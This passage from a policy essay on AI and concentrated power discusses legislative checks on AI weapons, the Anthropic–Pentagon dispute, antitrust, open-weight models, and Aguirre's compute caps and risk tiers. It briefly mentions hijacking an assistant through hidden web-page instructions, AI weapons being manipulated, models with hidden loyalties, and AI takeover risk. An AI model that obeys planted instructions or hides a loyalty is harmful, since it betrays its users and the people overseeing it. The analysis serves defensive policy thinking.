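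A stricter rule would require approval from outside the executive before the army could use AI weapons at home. The weapons could be built to operate only with two digital signatures, one from the military command and one from an official appointed by the legislature. If the South Korean troops had been AI weapons under this rule, they could not have left their base without the assembly's consent. An incoming missile leaves no time to collect signatures, so air defences would follow standing orders approved in advance. Domestic deployments are rarely that urgent, and an army that keeps some human units could use them in an emergency.

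Somebody also has to check that the rule works. Testers could use genuine credentials to give the machines illegal orders, such as an order to surround parliament, and report the results to the legislature. They would have to repeat the test after every software update, because an update could remove the requirement for a second signature. Developers' rules against helping people seize power add some protection, but only while the government leaves them in place.

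An AI that can refuse its commanders might wrongly judge a lawful order to be illegal in the middle of a war, or an enemy might persuade it that the order is illegal. A short list of forbidden acts, such as using force against the legislature or the courts, is therefore probably safer than a general instruction to judge which orders are legitimate.

### Strong AI for legislatures, courts and auditors

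Courts and legislatures developed their checks over centuries to deal with governments that worked at human speed. In the interview with Qureshi, Hadshar doubts that these checks will work on governments with vast AI workforces, and favours giving the best AI to several branches of government.

Suppose a ministry uses AI to write 400 regulations a month, and the parliamentary committee that supervises it has enough staff to read only 40. The ministry could put a wider power to detain people in one of the 360 that the committee doesn't read. With AI as good as the ministry's, the committee could check all 400 against the laws that authorise them and pick out the ten that most need its members' attention. Auditors could similarly examine every payment a department makes instead of a sample, and neither job requires an autonomous system.

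These bodies would need their own budgets and AI contracts. If the interior ministry bought the court's AI, it could choose a weaker version, see what the judges asked or cancel the service before an important case. They would also need access to the government's records, because even an excellent model can't find a payment that the ministry has hidden. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI decisions may be so complex that reviewing them requires more AI. A committee could then come to trust its own system as uncritically as the ministry trusts the one it uses. Staff could reduce that risk at modest cost by checking a random sample of the system's work by hand.

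Better analysis does not give a court more power to enforce its rulings. A judge with excellent AI can still do little if the president controls every police robot, so this safeguard depends on the military one.

### Limits on surveillance

When surveillance needed thousands of staff, its cost limited how many people a government could watch. When AI can monitor a city for $200 a day, only the law limits that number. Governments could require a warrant for each person whose messages they search, keep tax, health and location records in separate databases, and delete data they do not need. They could also set an annual limit on searches and have a court publish the total. If the published total rose from 5,000 to 500,000 in an election year, opposition parties could see the change and demand an explanation.

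Requiring governments to use AI lawfully is a weak check, because the law in many countries has not caught up with what AI can do. American agencies have bought people's location data from commercial brokers without a warrant. An analyst could once study only a few of these records, but AI could combine them into profiles of almost everyone. A rule that allows all lawful surveillance could therefore allow mass surveillance.

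Kulveit and colleagues accept that an AI-powered state might have less crime, but tighter limits would forbid some of the searches that would produce this benefit. Secret programmes and emergency exceptions are harder problems, because a court can only count the searches it knows about.

### Anthropic and the US defence department

According to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*, a $200 million contract between Anthropic and the US defence department collapsed over how the armed forces could use Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and said it could accept no restrictions.

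The government then did much more than switch to other suppliers. It designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that this label usually goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments. The government also ordered federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic and told military contractors not to do even unrelated business with it.

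Anthropic brought two cases, with opposite results.

| | Federal court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Subject | One designation and the wider measures against Anthropic | A parallel designation, in a narrower case |
| Result | Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic and permanently blocked the measures | Two judges upheld the designation and one dissented |

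Lin found that the designation was not based on a credible threat and was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism of the government's position (Law360, *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*). Her order left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude. As Popular AI (2026) explains in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, the government may reject a supplier's terms as a customer, but it may not use its other powers to punish the supplier for insisting on them.

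A month later, a panel of the appeals court in Washington backed the Pentagon and upheld the designation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had hostile states in mind and that the law covers suppliers that might sabotage a product or extract data from it, not a contractor that openly enforces its own terms. On 13 October, with the designation still in place, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

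By then the ruling made little practical difference to the Pentagon's own use of Claude. The Pentagon's chief technology officer said in September that the department had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models and that he expected to move the rest by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the department was already introducing other leading models adapted for military use.

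On one reading, Anthropic acted as a check on the government. Soldiers and analysts can refuse to spy on their fellow citizens, but if AI does their work, the company that supplies it may be one of the few parties left that can refuse. Anthropic stated its two limits openly and did not restrict most military uses. The government's response also matters for other suppliers, because a company that might well risk one contract by refusing probably won't refuse if it expects to lose its other customers too.

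On the other reading, an unelected company tried to set defence policy. Writing for a conservative legal site, Eastman (2026) stresses in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. A company with sensible limits today could later adopt foolish or self-interested ones, and an army cannot plan a campaign around terms of service that might change halfway through.

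This second argument justifies choosing another supplier, and perhaps requiring long notice before any supplier withdraws. It is a much weaker reason to tell contractors to stop unrelated business with Anthropic, because that would not make the Pentagon's software more reliable.

A presidential memo in June 2026 barred suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying an AI model that the armed forces depend on unless the government approves first. This protects troops from losing a system during a battle. It also means that a company that discovered such a model was helping a president overthrow the constitution would need the administration's permission to switch it off. The government can act quickly against a company's products. Constantin reports that it ordered Anthropic to suspend two models in June and that developers in India lost access overnight.

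The speed of the Pentagon's move shows that one supplier's refusal can achieve little in a competitive market, because the government needs only one company to accept. If five companies could do a job and each independently had an even chance of refusing a particular use, all five would refuse only about 3 per cent of the time (0.5⁵). Having several suppliers protects a state if one company is disloyal, but it also makes it easier for a ruler to find a company that will obey.

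Congress could address both complaints by legislating limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Elected representatives would then decide the limits, and no supplier could win a contract by offering to ignore them. The EU's AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for defence or national security, so a European supplier would also have only its contract to rely on. Even a good law would be hard to enforce in classified work, where the supplier may not know how the armed forces use its model. Congress would have to give its own inspectors the clearance and technical help to check how the model is used.

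## Competition, open models and public provision

The Pentagon could replace Claude within months because other companies sold models that were about as good. The hospital would need the same choice if it had a dispute with its supplier, and so would a court that wanted to use a different company's AI to check a ministry's work. Governments can protect that choice by enforcing competition law, letting developers publish their models, requiring companies to sell the models they use themselves, or paying for AI that no company owns.

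### Mergers, cloud services and portability

Merger review can prevent control from becoming concentrated, because an authority can go to court to stop a purchase before it happens. In 2020 Nvidia agreed to buy Arm, a British company that licenses chip designs to many of Nvidia's competitors. The US Federal Trade Commission sued in December 2021, arguing that Nvidia could use Arm to hold those competitors back. Nvidia abandoned the purchase two months later, and Arm is still independent.

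Companies can also absorb a rival without buying it. In July 2025, after OpenAI's planned purchase of Windsurf fell through, Google paid about $2.4 billion to license Windsurf's technology and hire its chief executive, Varun Mohan, and some of his researchers. Google took no stake in the company, so the deal did not look like a merger. Authorities can still examine such deals. Britain's did so in 2024, when Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection, but cleared the deal. Stricter review could discourage investment in start-ups, because investors fund them partly in the hope that a large company will buy them. It could also block mergers that small developers may need to challenge a large one.

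Rules on access apply to the companies that supply AI developers. An authority could require cloud companies to serve competing developers on the same terms as their own AI teams, or ban fees that make it expensive to leave. The EU's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, requires cloud companies to help customers move to a competitor, and is due to end switching charges in January 2027. This will help the hospital more than OpenAI, because many cloud companies could take on the hospital's data but few have 1.7 million spare chips. While chips are scarce, equal terms only change who has to wait for them, and a cloud company that must share its newest chips has less reason to buy them.

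Portability makes it easier for customers to leave. A Muse user could take her standing instructions and past conversations to a competing agent. The hospital could take every correction its doctors had made to draft letters and use them to adjust a replacement product. It would still have to repeat the clinical tests on its X-ray product, which cause most of the delay in switching. Portability also creates a security risk, since a complete copy of someone's history with an agent would be very useful to a thief.

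### The cases against Google

The Department of Justice sued Google in October 2020 over its monopoly of online search, when Google handled about 90 per cent of American queries. The court ruled against Google in August 2024, and Judge Amit Mehta entered the final judgment on 5 December 2025, more than five years after the case began. Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies In United States v. Google* (2025) explains that generative AI was barely on the market in 2020 but had become a plausible substitute for many searches by the time Mehta chose the remedies. He therefore applied the remedies to Google's Gemini as well.

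The judgment lasts six years and deals mainly with how Google distributes its products. Google had paid phone makers and browser companies to make its search engine the default. It may no longer sign exclusive contracts for Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app. It also may not refuse to license its other apps to a phone maker that won't install Gemini. Any deal that makes Google the default search engine must end after a year, so that competitors can bid for the position. A phone maker can also choose Google for its browser and another company for its voice assistant.

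Google must also give approved competitors some of its search data and supply them with search results for five years while they build their own systems. The competitors are not allowed to train language models on those results, and Google does not have to share its algorithms or trained models.

The ban on tying products together matters most for AI because it stops Google from using its control of search to put Gemini on every phone. But Google can still pay to be the default, and few competitors can match its offers. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that federal enforcers asked an appeals court in July 2026 to reverse the part of the decision that allows these payments. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* quotes state enforcers' warning that Google would otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults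 with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct".

Google has appealed too. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides asked for a hearing to be held as early as 9 December 2026. They also disagree about how to carry out the current order, so it is too early to tell whether the remedies will win competitors many users.

American judges have been unwilling to break up technology companies. Mehta let Google keep Chrome. In a separate case, a judge in Virginia left Google's advertising technology business intact and set rules for its conduct instead, according to Law360's *DOJ Ad Tech Judge Won't Break Up Google's Biz*. Federal enforcers have failed in all three attempts to break up a major technology company, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, with trials against Amazon and Apple still to come.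 A government that wants AI suppliers to stay independent has a much better chance of blocking a merger than of undoing one years later.

The European Commission can act faster under the Digital Markets Act, which sets duties for the largest platforms in advance. On 16 July 2026 it ordered Google to open Android to competing AI assistants and share search data with competitors, as Stan reported in *EU forces Google to open Android under Digital Markets Act* (2026). Google must share the data, in anonymised form, by the end of 2026 and open Android by the middle of 2027, according to Gizchina's *The EU Just Ordered Google to Open Android to Every AI Assistant* (2026).

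The Commission wants users to be able to call up any assistant by voice and have it act for them in their apps. On a phone, an assistant with those powers is the coordinator that chooses which other services a person uses. If Gemini were the only assistant that could open a banking app or book a taxi, Google would control that choice for most Android users, even if they could download other assistants.

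*Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports Google's warning that giving outside apps such deep access bypasses safety guardrails in the hardware and risks a security catastrophe. Google has an obvious interest in making this argument, but an attacker who hijacks an assistant through a hidden instruction on a web page could indeed use every app that the assistant can open. Gemini has the same weakness, so the Commission could require every assistant, including Google's, to pass the same security test.

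### How far open models trail

An open-weight model gives its users a different kind of protection, because its developer cannot withdraw copies they have already downloaded. That protection is more useful if the model is nearly as good as the best closed ones. For each major open model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days from when a public closed model first scored at least as well on an index of many tests to when the open model's developer published its weights.

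| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with a score of 337, against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2. It was 93 days behind, and the gap grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. A hospital choosing an open model that month would therefore have had to use a Chinese one or accept one about three months further behind.

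The gap is wider for some dangerous skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity ability, performed about as well as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier. Both comparisons leave out models that companies haven't released, so the gap between open models and the best AI inside a leading company is probably larger.

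Open models are good enough for a lot of paid work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that the open models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. They report that Fireworks, a company that runs models for other businesses, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August, twice the volume OpenAI's service for developers had handled at the end of March.

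Few people can run the largest open models themselves. One of them, Ergo, appears to have about 1.1 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, they would take up 550 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model would need at least seven of them. A server with eight costs several hundred thousand dollars. A hospital group could afford that, but a village clinic would have to use a much smaller model or rent time from a company like Fireworks.

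Renting an open model still spreads control. *Distinguishing ways AI can be “concentrated”* separates concentration of development from concentration of services and of control over what the AI does. One company might develop a model that fifty others run. If one of the fifty raised its prices or refused to serve the clinic, the clinic could move to another and keep the same model, with no new clinical tests. With a closed model, the clinic could do this only if the developer licensed the model to several hosts, and the developer could end those licences.

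### The case for plural AI, and two objections

Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and author who spent thirteen years at Microsoft, argues for "plural AI", in which as many people as possible have access to capable AI. Naam, who was born in Egypt under a dictatorship, regards concentrated power as the greatest risk. In an interview reproduced in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (Naam, 2026), he considers several competing closed developers much safer than one, with open models as an additional protection. He expects that competition to last because customers can switch between language models with almost no effort or expense, which is not true of operating systems.

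Naam also thinks wide access makes defence easier. A hospital with a strong model could find the flaws in its own software before a criminal did. Developers could use one another's models to check their own, which would be impossible if only one company had a good model. In *Two AI Futures to Choose From* (2026), Naam accepts that a plural world would have accidents and malicious use, but puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict access.

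In *Keep The Future Human*, Aguirre had already raised two objections to relying on open models. The first is that anyone who has a model's weights can remove most of its safety measures, and people generally do. A closed developer can ban a customer who asks for help with an attack, or fix a weakness in its safeguards the same day, but Moonshot AI can do neither for a copy of its open model Kimi on someone else's server.

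In response to concerns about misuse, Naam argues that every technology has caused damage and that the proposed controls could themselves lead to totalitarianism. He and Aguirre therefore disagree mainly about how bad the worst misuse could be. Naam says he would change his mind if he believed that an AI model by itself posed a material risk of human extinction. Aguirre wants the world to avoid building models that powerful, whether open or closed.

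Aguirre's second objection is that open alternatives did not end the dominance of Microsoft, Apple and Google in operating systems. Android supports his point, because its core code is open and the Commission still had to order Google to give other assistants equal access. But Linux, which is also open, runs most of the world's servers, where the customers are companies with their own engineers. Businesses might therefore adopt open AI models widely while most consumers keep the assistant that came with their phone. Personal agents also weaken Naam's claim that switching is nearly free, because an agent that has learned someone's habits and accounts is much harder to replace than a chatbot.

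Publishing the weights does not give users control over the next model either. In a ScheerPost article, Tim Scott (2026) argues that an open-weight release gives the public access to a corporate product without ownership or a say in how the company develops it. Developers also often keep the training data secret, and auditors have had the most success in finding a hidden loyalty when they could examine that data. If Moonshot AI stopped publishing its models, users would keep Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it would fall further behind newer models every month.

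### Whether to wait before restricting open models

In July 2026, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Amazon, Meta and more than a hundred other organisations signed a letter supporting open-weight AI. Anthropic did not sign, saying it supported open models without dangerous capabilities. However, Scott Alexander points out in *Open Questions On Open Weights* that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking skills within a year. The companies' positions mostly match their businesses. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, while Anthropic has never published a model's weights. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* that OpenAI has released two open models but keeps its strongest ones closed.

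Alexander doubts that open models will remain acceptable for long, but opposes spending political effort on banning them now. He thinks closed models' lead of about six months would give society time to prepare for an open model that might turn against people. He also expects early harm from misuse to prompt government action. Criminals would use open models to steal billions of dollars, he predicts, and public outrage would lead the government to act long before the internet collapsed. He expects the same response to a small biological attack, which he thinks would come before a much larger one because AI would make attackers twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective.

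Alexander acknowledges that biological attacks are rare and AI improves quickly, so there might be no small attack to serve as a warning. How likely that is depends on how often people attempt attacks. Suppose AI takes a year to go from doubling an attacker's effectiveness to multiplying it a thousandfold. If attempts happen at random and average one every two years, the chance of at least one during that year is 39 per cent (1 − e⁻⁰·⁵). Alexander thinks AI would also make attempts more frequent. If it raised the average to two a year, the chance would be 86 per cent (1 − e⁻²).

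His argument is weaker on what happens after the warning. A government could stop its companies from publishing new models, but it couldn't recall the copies already on people's computers, and the best open models come from China. Waiting is reasonable while open models add little to what a criminal can already do, but it becomes much riskier once a single release could do permanent damage. Developers should therefore test a model's dangerous skills, with its safeguards removed, before they publish it.

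### Selling what a company uses itself

Exclusive access creates the opposite danger. Cotra proposes requiring AI companies to sell any model they use internally and having an outside body verify compliance.

That body would need to watch for several loopholes. A company could technically sell a model for $1 million per question. It could run a million copies for its own researchers and offer customers the capacity of a thousand. It could also describe its best model as an unfinished experiment, which would often be true, since developers train many versions they never release. The rule would need to set a fair price, a minimum share of capacity for customers, and a deadline that starts when staff begin using a model for ordinary work. Evaluators who already work inside the company could compare its internal records with its price list. No government has tried such a rule, so there is no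 direct evidence of how well it would work.

The rule would have conflicted with one of the most careful releases so far. In spring 2026, Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software weaknesses on its own. Britain's AI Security Institute found that it could carry out multi-stage attacks. Anthropic judged the model too dangerous for general release and limited access to its own staff, a few customers and the partners in Project Glasswing, which included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google and JPMorgan Chase. The partners were to use Mythos to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar.

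This decision lowered the risk of misuse. If Anthropic had sold Mythos to everyone on the first day, criminals could have searched for the same flaws as the partners, and an attacker needs to find only one that nobody has fixed. But the decision also gave one company's staff a hacking tool that most governments lacked, and let the company choose who could defend themselves with it. A bank outside Project Glasswing had to rely on the partners to fix the software it used. Anthropic seems to have used this power responsibly, but nobody outside the company had agreed on how it should choose who got access.

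Other choices would have shifted the balance between the two risks.

| Decision | Who gets the full model | Risk of misuse by outsiders | Risk from exclusive access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it inside the company | Only the company's staff | Lowest, unless someone steals the model | Highest |
| Project Glasswing | Staff and partners that Anthropic selects | Low | High, because everyone else depends on Anthropic's choices |
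| Sell a restricted version to the public | Staff and approved organisations | Moderate, because criminals will look for ways round the restrictions | Lower, because many people have most of the model's abilities |
| Cotra's rule without exceptions | Anyone who can pay | High, although the company can still ban customers | Low, although the company can run more copies |
| Publish the weights | Anyone with the hardware | Highest, and irreversible | Lowest |

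Anthropic has since moved towards the third option. In November 2026 it announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which it describes as the same underlying model. Fable is on general sale with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. This protects the public fairly well against criminals. A court or newspaper could buy Fable, which has nearly all of Mythos's abilities, but Anthropic still decides who gets the remaining ones.

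*Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026) warns that a company in this position may begin to see itself as the governor of the technology, even if its staff are thoughtful. Cotra's rule could accommodate dangerous models without letting the company decide who gets full access. The company would have to offer every model it used, but could ask a public agency for permission to restrict a particular skill. The agency would choose who received the unrestricted version, and could include competing developers, hospitals, foreign governments, and auditors who report to the legislature.

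Any restriction should also expire. If open models trail the best closed ones by 6 to 7 months on cybersecurity, keeping a hacking model from the public gives defenders about half a year. After that, criminals can download a similar model, and the restriction mostly hinders law-abiding people who need the model for defence. The agency could renew the restriction if open models had not caught up, but the company would have to justify the renewal.

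### Public models and computing

A public institution could run AI that no company can withdraw. Aguirre suggests models developed by governments under democratic oversight, or by non-profit organisations like Mozilla, which makes Firefox. He also proposes that governments use some of the tax they collect from AI companies to buy shares in them and pay the dividends to the public. That would spread the income from AI, but the same executives would remain in control if the fund holding the shares never used its votes.

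Two Swiss universities and Switzerland's national supercomputing centre released a public model, Apertus, in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They published the training data and methods along with the weights, so outsiders can search these for the source of a bias, which most corporate open models don't allow. Apertus was always much less capable than the best closed models. It could draft a hospital letter, but it would be little help to a court facing a ministry that used OpenAI's newest model.

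Public computing capacity is small compared with the companies'. Britain's Isambard-AI, one of the most powerful public AI computers in Europe when it opened in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly comparable to an H100. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI was using more than 300 times as much computing power at the end of that year. The European Commission has proposed up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Unless they used much better chips, all five together would have less than a third of OpenAI's 2025 capacity.

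A public computing centre can be useful without matching OpenAI. Running a finished model takes far less computing power than developing one, so the centre could host the best open models for courts, universities and hospitals. If a company then threatened to cut off a hospital, it could switch to the public service and use a model a few months behind the company's. For this to work, the centre would need spare capacity, and the hospital would have to test the public service before an emergency.

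Public ownership can also give a government more control, because a minister in charge of the only public AI service could cut off access for courts and newspapers. An independent board, a budget fixed for several years and customers' freedom to use other suppliers would make this harder, as they do for public broadcasters. Taxpayers would have to fund capacity that often stood idle, and might reasonably prefer to spend the money on other services, such as nursing.

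### Assistants with a duty to their users

Some protections restrict what a supplier can do with its position without changing the number of suppliers. Aguirre wants AI assistants to have a fiduciary duty to their users, just as lawyers must put their clients' interests ahead of their own. He wants this duty to apply especially when a user's interests conflict with those of the company that provides the assistant. He would make such assistants available to everyone through public bodies, non-profits or certified companies.

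A fiduciary duty could affect Meta's plan to charge businesses when Muse completes a sale. Suppose one shop sells a kettle for $40 and pays Meta nothing, while another sells the same kettle for $42 and pays Meta a fee. An assistant with this duty would have to recommend the $40 kettle. Meta could still earn money from subscriptions, but not by steering people towards whoever paid it most.

Few users would notice a breach. If 10 million people each bought one thing a week through an agent, and it steered one purchase in twenty to an option that cost $2 more, they would lose a total of $52 million a year, but each person would lose only about $5, too little to be worth a lawsuit. A regulator would have to find the bias by submitting thousands of requests that were identical except for the seller's fee. The regulator could run similar tests on what an assistant tells people about an election,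 although deciding which answer serves a voter's interests is much harder than comparing two prices.

The duty also adds compliance costs, which burden small competitors most. Because it would protect only the user, it would have to come second to the law. Otherwise, an assistant could help a corrupt minister break the law out of loyalty.

### Whether competition leaves too little time for safety

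Cotra considered the idea of keeping several companies equally capable and concluded that it would be difficult to arrange and would conflict with preventing an AI takeover. A company that is six months ahead can spend up to six months on safety work and still release its model first. If its competitors are only a week behind, it may lose customers after even a short delay. Any measure that helps competitors catch up could therefore make developers less likely to notice a dangerous aim in a model before they rely on it.

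Christiano makes a related argument about theft in an interview (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He gives a one-in-three chance that, without any slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. He wants developers to pause progress on their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. He argues that if China stole a model during a period of very rapid progress, American companies would feel unable to slow down even if their own models were going wrong. Publishing the weights of such a model would presumably put those companies under the same pressure.

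Some people conclude that the most careful company should get as far ahead as it can. Alexander wants to keep open a plan in which responsible companies build very powerful AI early, use their lead to make it safer and release it just before less careful competitors catch up. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this amounts to openly racing for dominance, because in both cases a group that considers itself the good side speeds up out of distrust of everyone else.

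A company with a lead has time to work on safety, but it could instead use that time to train a stronger model, which would extend its lead and its exclusive access. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are also roughly level at present, so neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could pause for long without falling behind the other. Adding a fourth or fifth strong developer would therefore reduce the time for safety work by less than the objection suggests, though it could make an agreement to slow down harder to reach.

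Competition may also improve safety testing. Naam proposes that developers check one another's AI, which requires at least two developers with good models. Independent evaluators also need access to models from companies other than the one they are assessing. The benefit is smaller if the models share blind spots, as Kim and colleagues' results suggest many do.

Governments can also choose measures that affect the race very little. Portability, access to Android and a fiduciary duty give people more control over the AI products they use without helping anyone train a stronger model. But cheaper chips for new developers and publishing leading models' weights directly speed up competitors. A government worried about both concentration and safety could adopt the first group now and be more cautious about the second.

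Developers could also slow down together, but competition law may forbid it. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, and the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging". That suspicion is reasonable, because companies allowed to delay their models together could use the delay to protect their profits. A narrower exemption could let them agree on safety tests and the length of a pause but still ban agreements on prices or customers. Smaller developers would need to be able to join on the same terms, or the leaders could agree on tests that only they could afford.

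## Limits on autonomy and who would enforce them

Companies that wanted to slow down together would have to agree on whether to limit a model's capability, the computing power behind it, or its freedom to act without a person. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) wants governments to limit all three. They would prohibit AI far more capable than people, and make general systems that act on their own so risky for their makers that most companies would build tools instead.

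### Caps on computing power

Aguirre starts with computing power because officials can count it. In the chapter *How to not build AGI*, he proposes that developers report every model that takes more than 10²⁵ operations to train or runs at more than 10¹⁸ operations a second. An operation is a single addition or multiplication. Governments would prohibit any model above 10²⁷ operations in total or 10²⁰ a second.

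An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the two speed thresholds correspond to roughly 1,000 and 100,000 chips. Chips rarely reach full speed in training. At 40 per cent of full speed, 100,000 chips would reach the total cap in about 290 days (10²⁷ ÷ (0.4 × 10²⁰) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds). Few companies control that many chips, and Aguirre thinks a handful of large firms could supply all the information governments need.

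His counting method also determines whether a hospital's twenty products count as one system or twenty. Under the rules in the essay's *Appendixes*, the total for any AI output covers all the computing that could have changed it, including the training of every model that contributed. The count restarts only where a person has significantly changed the input. Suppose the hospital's orchestrator combines reports from twenty products, each with its own model that took 10²⁶ operations to train. The total for the orchestrator's plan would then be 2 × 10²⁷ operations, twice the cap. The count would restart if managers rewrote each report before passing it on, but probably not if they only clicked "approve".

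The method therefore treats separate tools as one system once people stop doing real work between them. But it also lets the hospital stay under the cap by depending on a single developer. If all twenty products used the same base model, its training would count only once, and the plan's total would be little more than 10²⁶ operations.

Computing power is also only a rough guide to what a model can do. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Aguirre's cap would have stopped none of these models, including those that advanced the frontier. Aguirre expected that better algorithms might require a lower cap. Faster chips create a related problem, because a fixed cap would apply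 to smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually perhaps to single chips.

### Tiers of risk

Aguirre also sorts AI systems into five tiers by their autonomy, generality and intelligence. Autonomy is strong if a system can do complex tasks in the real world without significant human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. Generality is strong if the system handles a wide range of work, including tasks it wasn't specifically trained for. Intelligence is strong if the system matches human experts at what it does best.

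| Tier | What puts a system there | Duties before training | Duties before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three | None | None |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | None | Possibly a safety case, depending on the use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Register with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Get a safety and security plan approved | A stricter safety case and an off switch that nobody can remove |
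| RT-4 | Above either cap on computing | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that the risk of major harm stays below an agreed level.

Suppose a company sells a product that calculates doses of blood-pressure drugs for patients in intensive care. It does this as well as a specialist but can do nothing else. A doctor must approve every dose, and the drug pump changes its rate only when the doctor inserts a key card. The product is strong only in intelligence, so it belongs in RT-1.

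The company then releases a version that reads the patient's monitors, adjusts the pump every few minutes and calls a doctor only when something looks wrong. Its medical knowledge is the same, but it is now also strong in autonomy, which moves it to RT-2. The company needs an approved safety case, and independent auditors must try to make the product fail, both from outside and with access to its internal workings. If the company trains a new model for this version, it must register first.

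The key card matters because Aguirre's definition includes systems that someone could *easily* make autonomous. If the hospital could have switched off the need for the doctor's approval in the settings, the first version would have belonged in RT-2 from the start. A company that wanted the lighter rules would have to build the need for approval into the equipment. This largely fixes the problem of calling a product a tool when only a setting separates it from an agent.

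The product would move to RT-3 if the company rebuilt it on a general model that also admitted patients and wrote the rota. Personal agents such as Dots are probably already in RT-3, because they act across many domains and run on models that match experts at many tasks. Aguirre published the tiers in March 2025. A government that adopted them in late 2026 would have to demand safety plans for products that millions of people already use.

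### Liability for the riskiest combination

Regulators may take years to set up licensing, so Aguirre wants legislators to change liability law first. A patient who sues over a faulty product often has to prove that its maker was careless. For systems that combine strong autonomy, generality and intelligence, he proposes strict liability, under which the patient would only have to prove that the system caused the harm. Liability would also be joint and several, so each responsible company would owe the full amount. If a court awarded the patient $5 million and the small firm that set up the system could pay only $1 million, she could collect the other $4 million from the model's developer.

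Executives and directors would be personally liable for gross negligence or deliberate misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. Judges could also order a company to stop training or running a dangerous system. The dosing product would stay under ordinary liability even after it began to act alone, because its job is narrow.

This would push companies towards narrow tools and systems that wait for people. It would do less to spread control, since one firm could own a thousand narrow tools. Strict liability might even leave fewer firms in the market for general agents, because a small developer would struggle to insure against an unlimited claim.

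Aguirre's exemption for small models would be safer with a much lower computing threshold. The threshold must be at least ten times lower than the caps, but it could still be as high as 10²⁶ training operations. If legislators chose that figure, many of Anthropic's 2026 models might escape strict liability despite being general, capable and able to act alone. They would still have to meet the limit on running speed, and Aguirre counts some computing that companies may leave out, such as the preparation of training data.

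### What chips can verify

Governments could use the chips themselves to check compliance with the caps. Many phones already have hardware that accepts only approved software and makes a stolen phone useless to the thief. Aguirre proposes similar features for AI chips, under a remote authority he calls a governor.

1. The governor sends a cluster of chips a digitally signed licence for a certain amount of computing.
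2. The chips check the signature, count the operations they perform and report the total.
3. When they have used up the licence, they stop until the governor sends another.

Chips could also connect only to others on an approved list, which would limit cluster size, or stop working if moved to another country. After a training run, they could produce cryptographic proof of the code, data and computing that went into the model. The reports could leave out customers' data and the models. Aguirre thinks existing chips can support a first version, though a robust one would need new designs.

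But a chip that counts operations cannot detect whether a doctor looked at a dose before approving it. Hardware can therefore help enforce the caps, but the tiers still depend on auditors who watch how people use a product. Keep The Future Human also suggests that developers prove mathematically that a system has certain properties, such as a working off switch. Engineers can do this for short programs, but not yet for large AI models.

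### Perplexity and the OpenAI proposal

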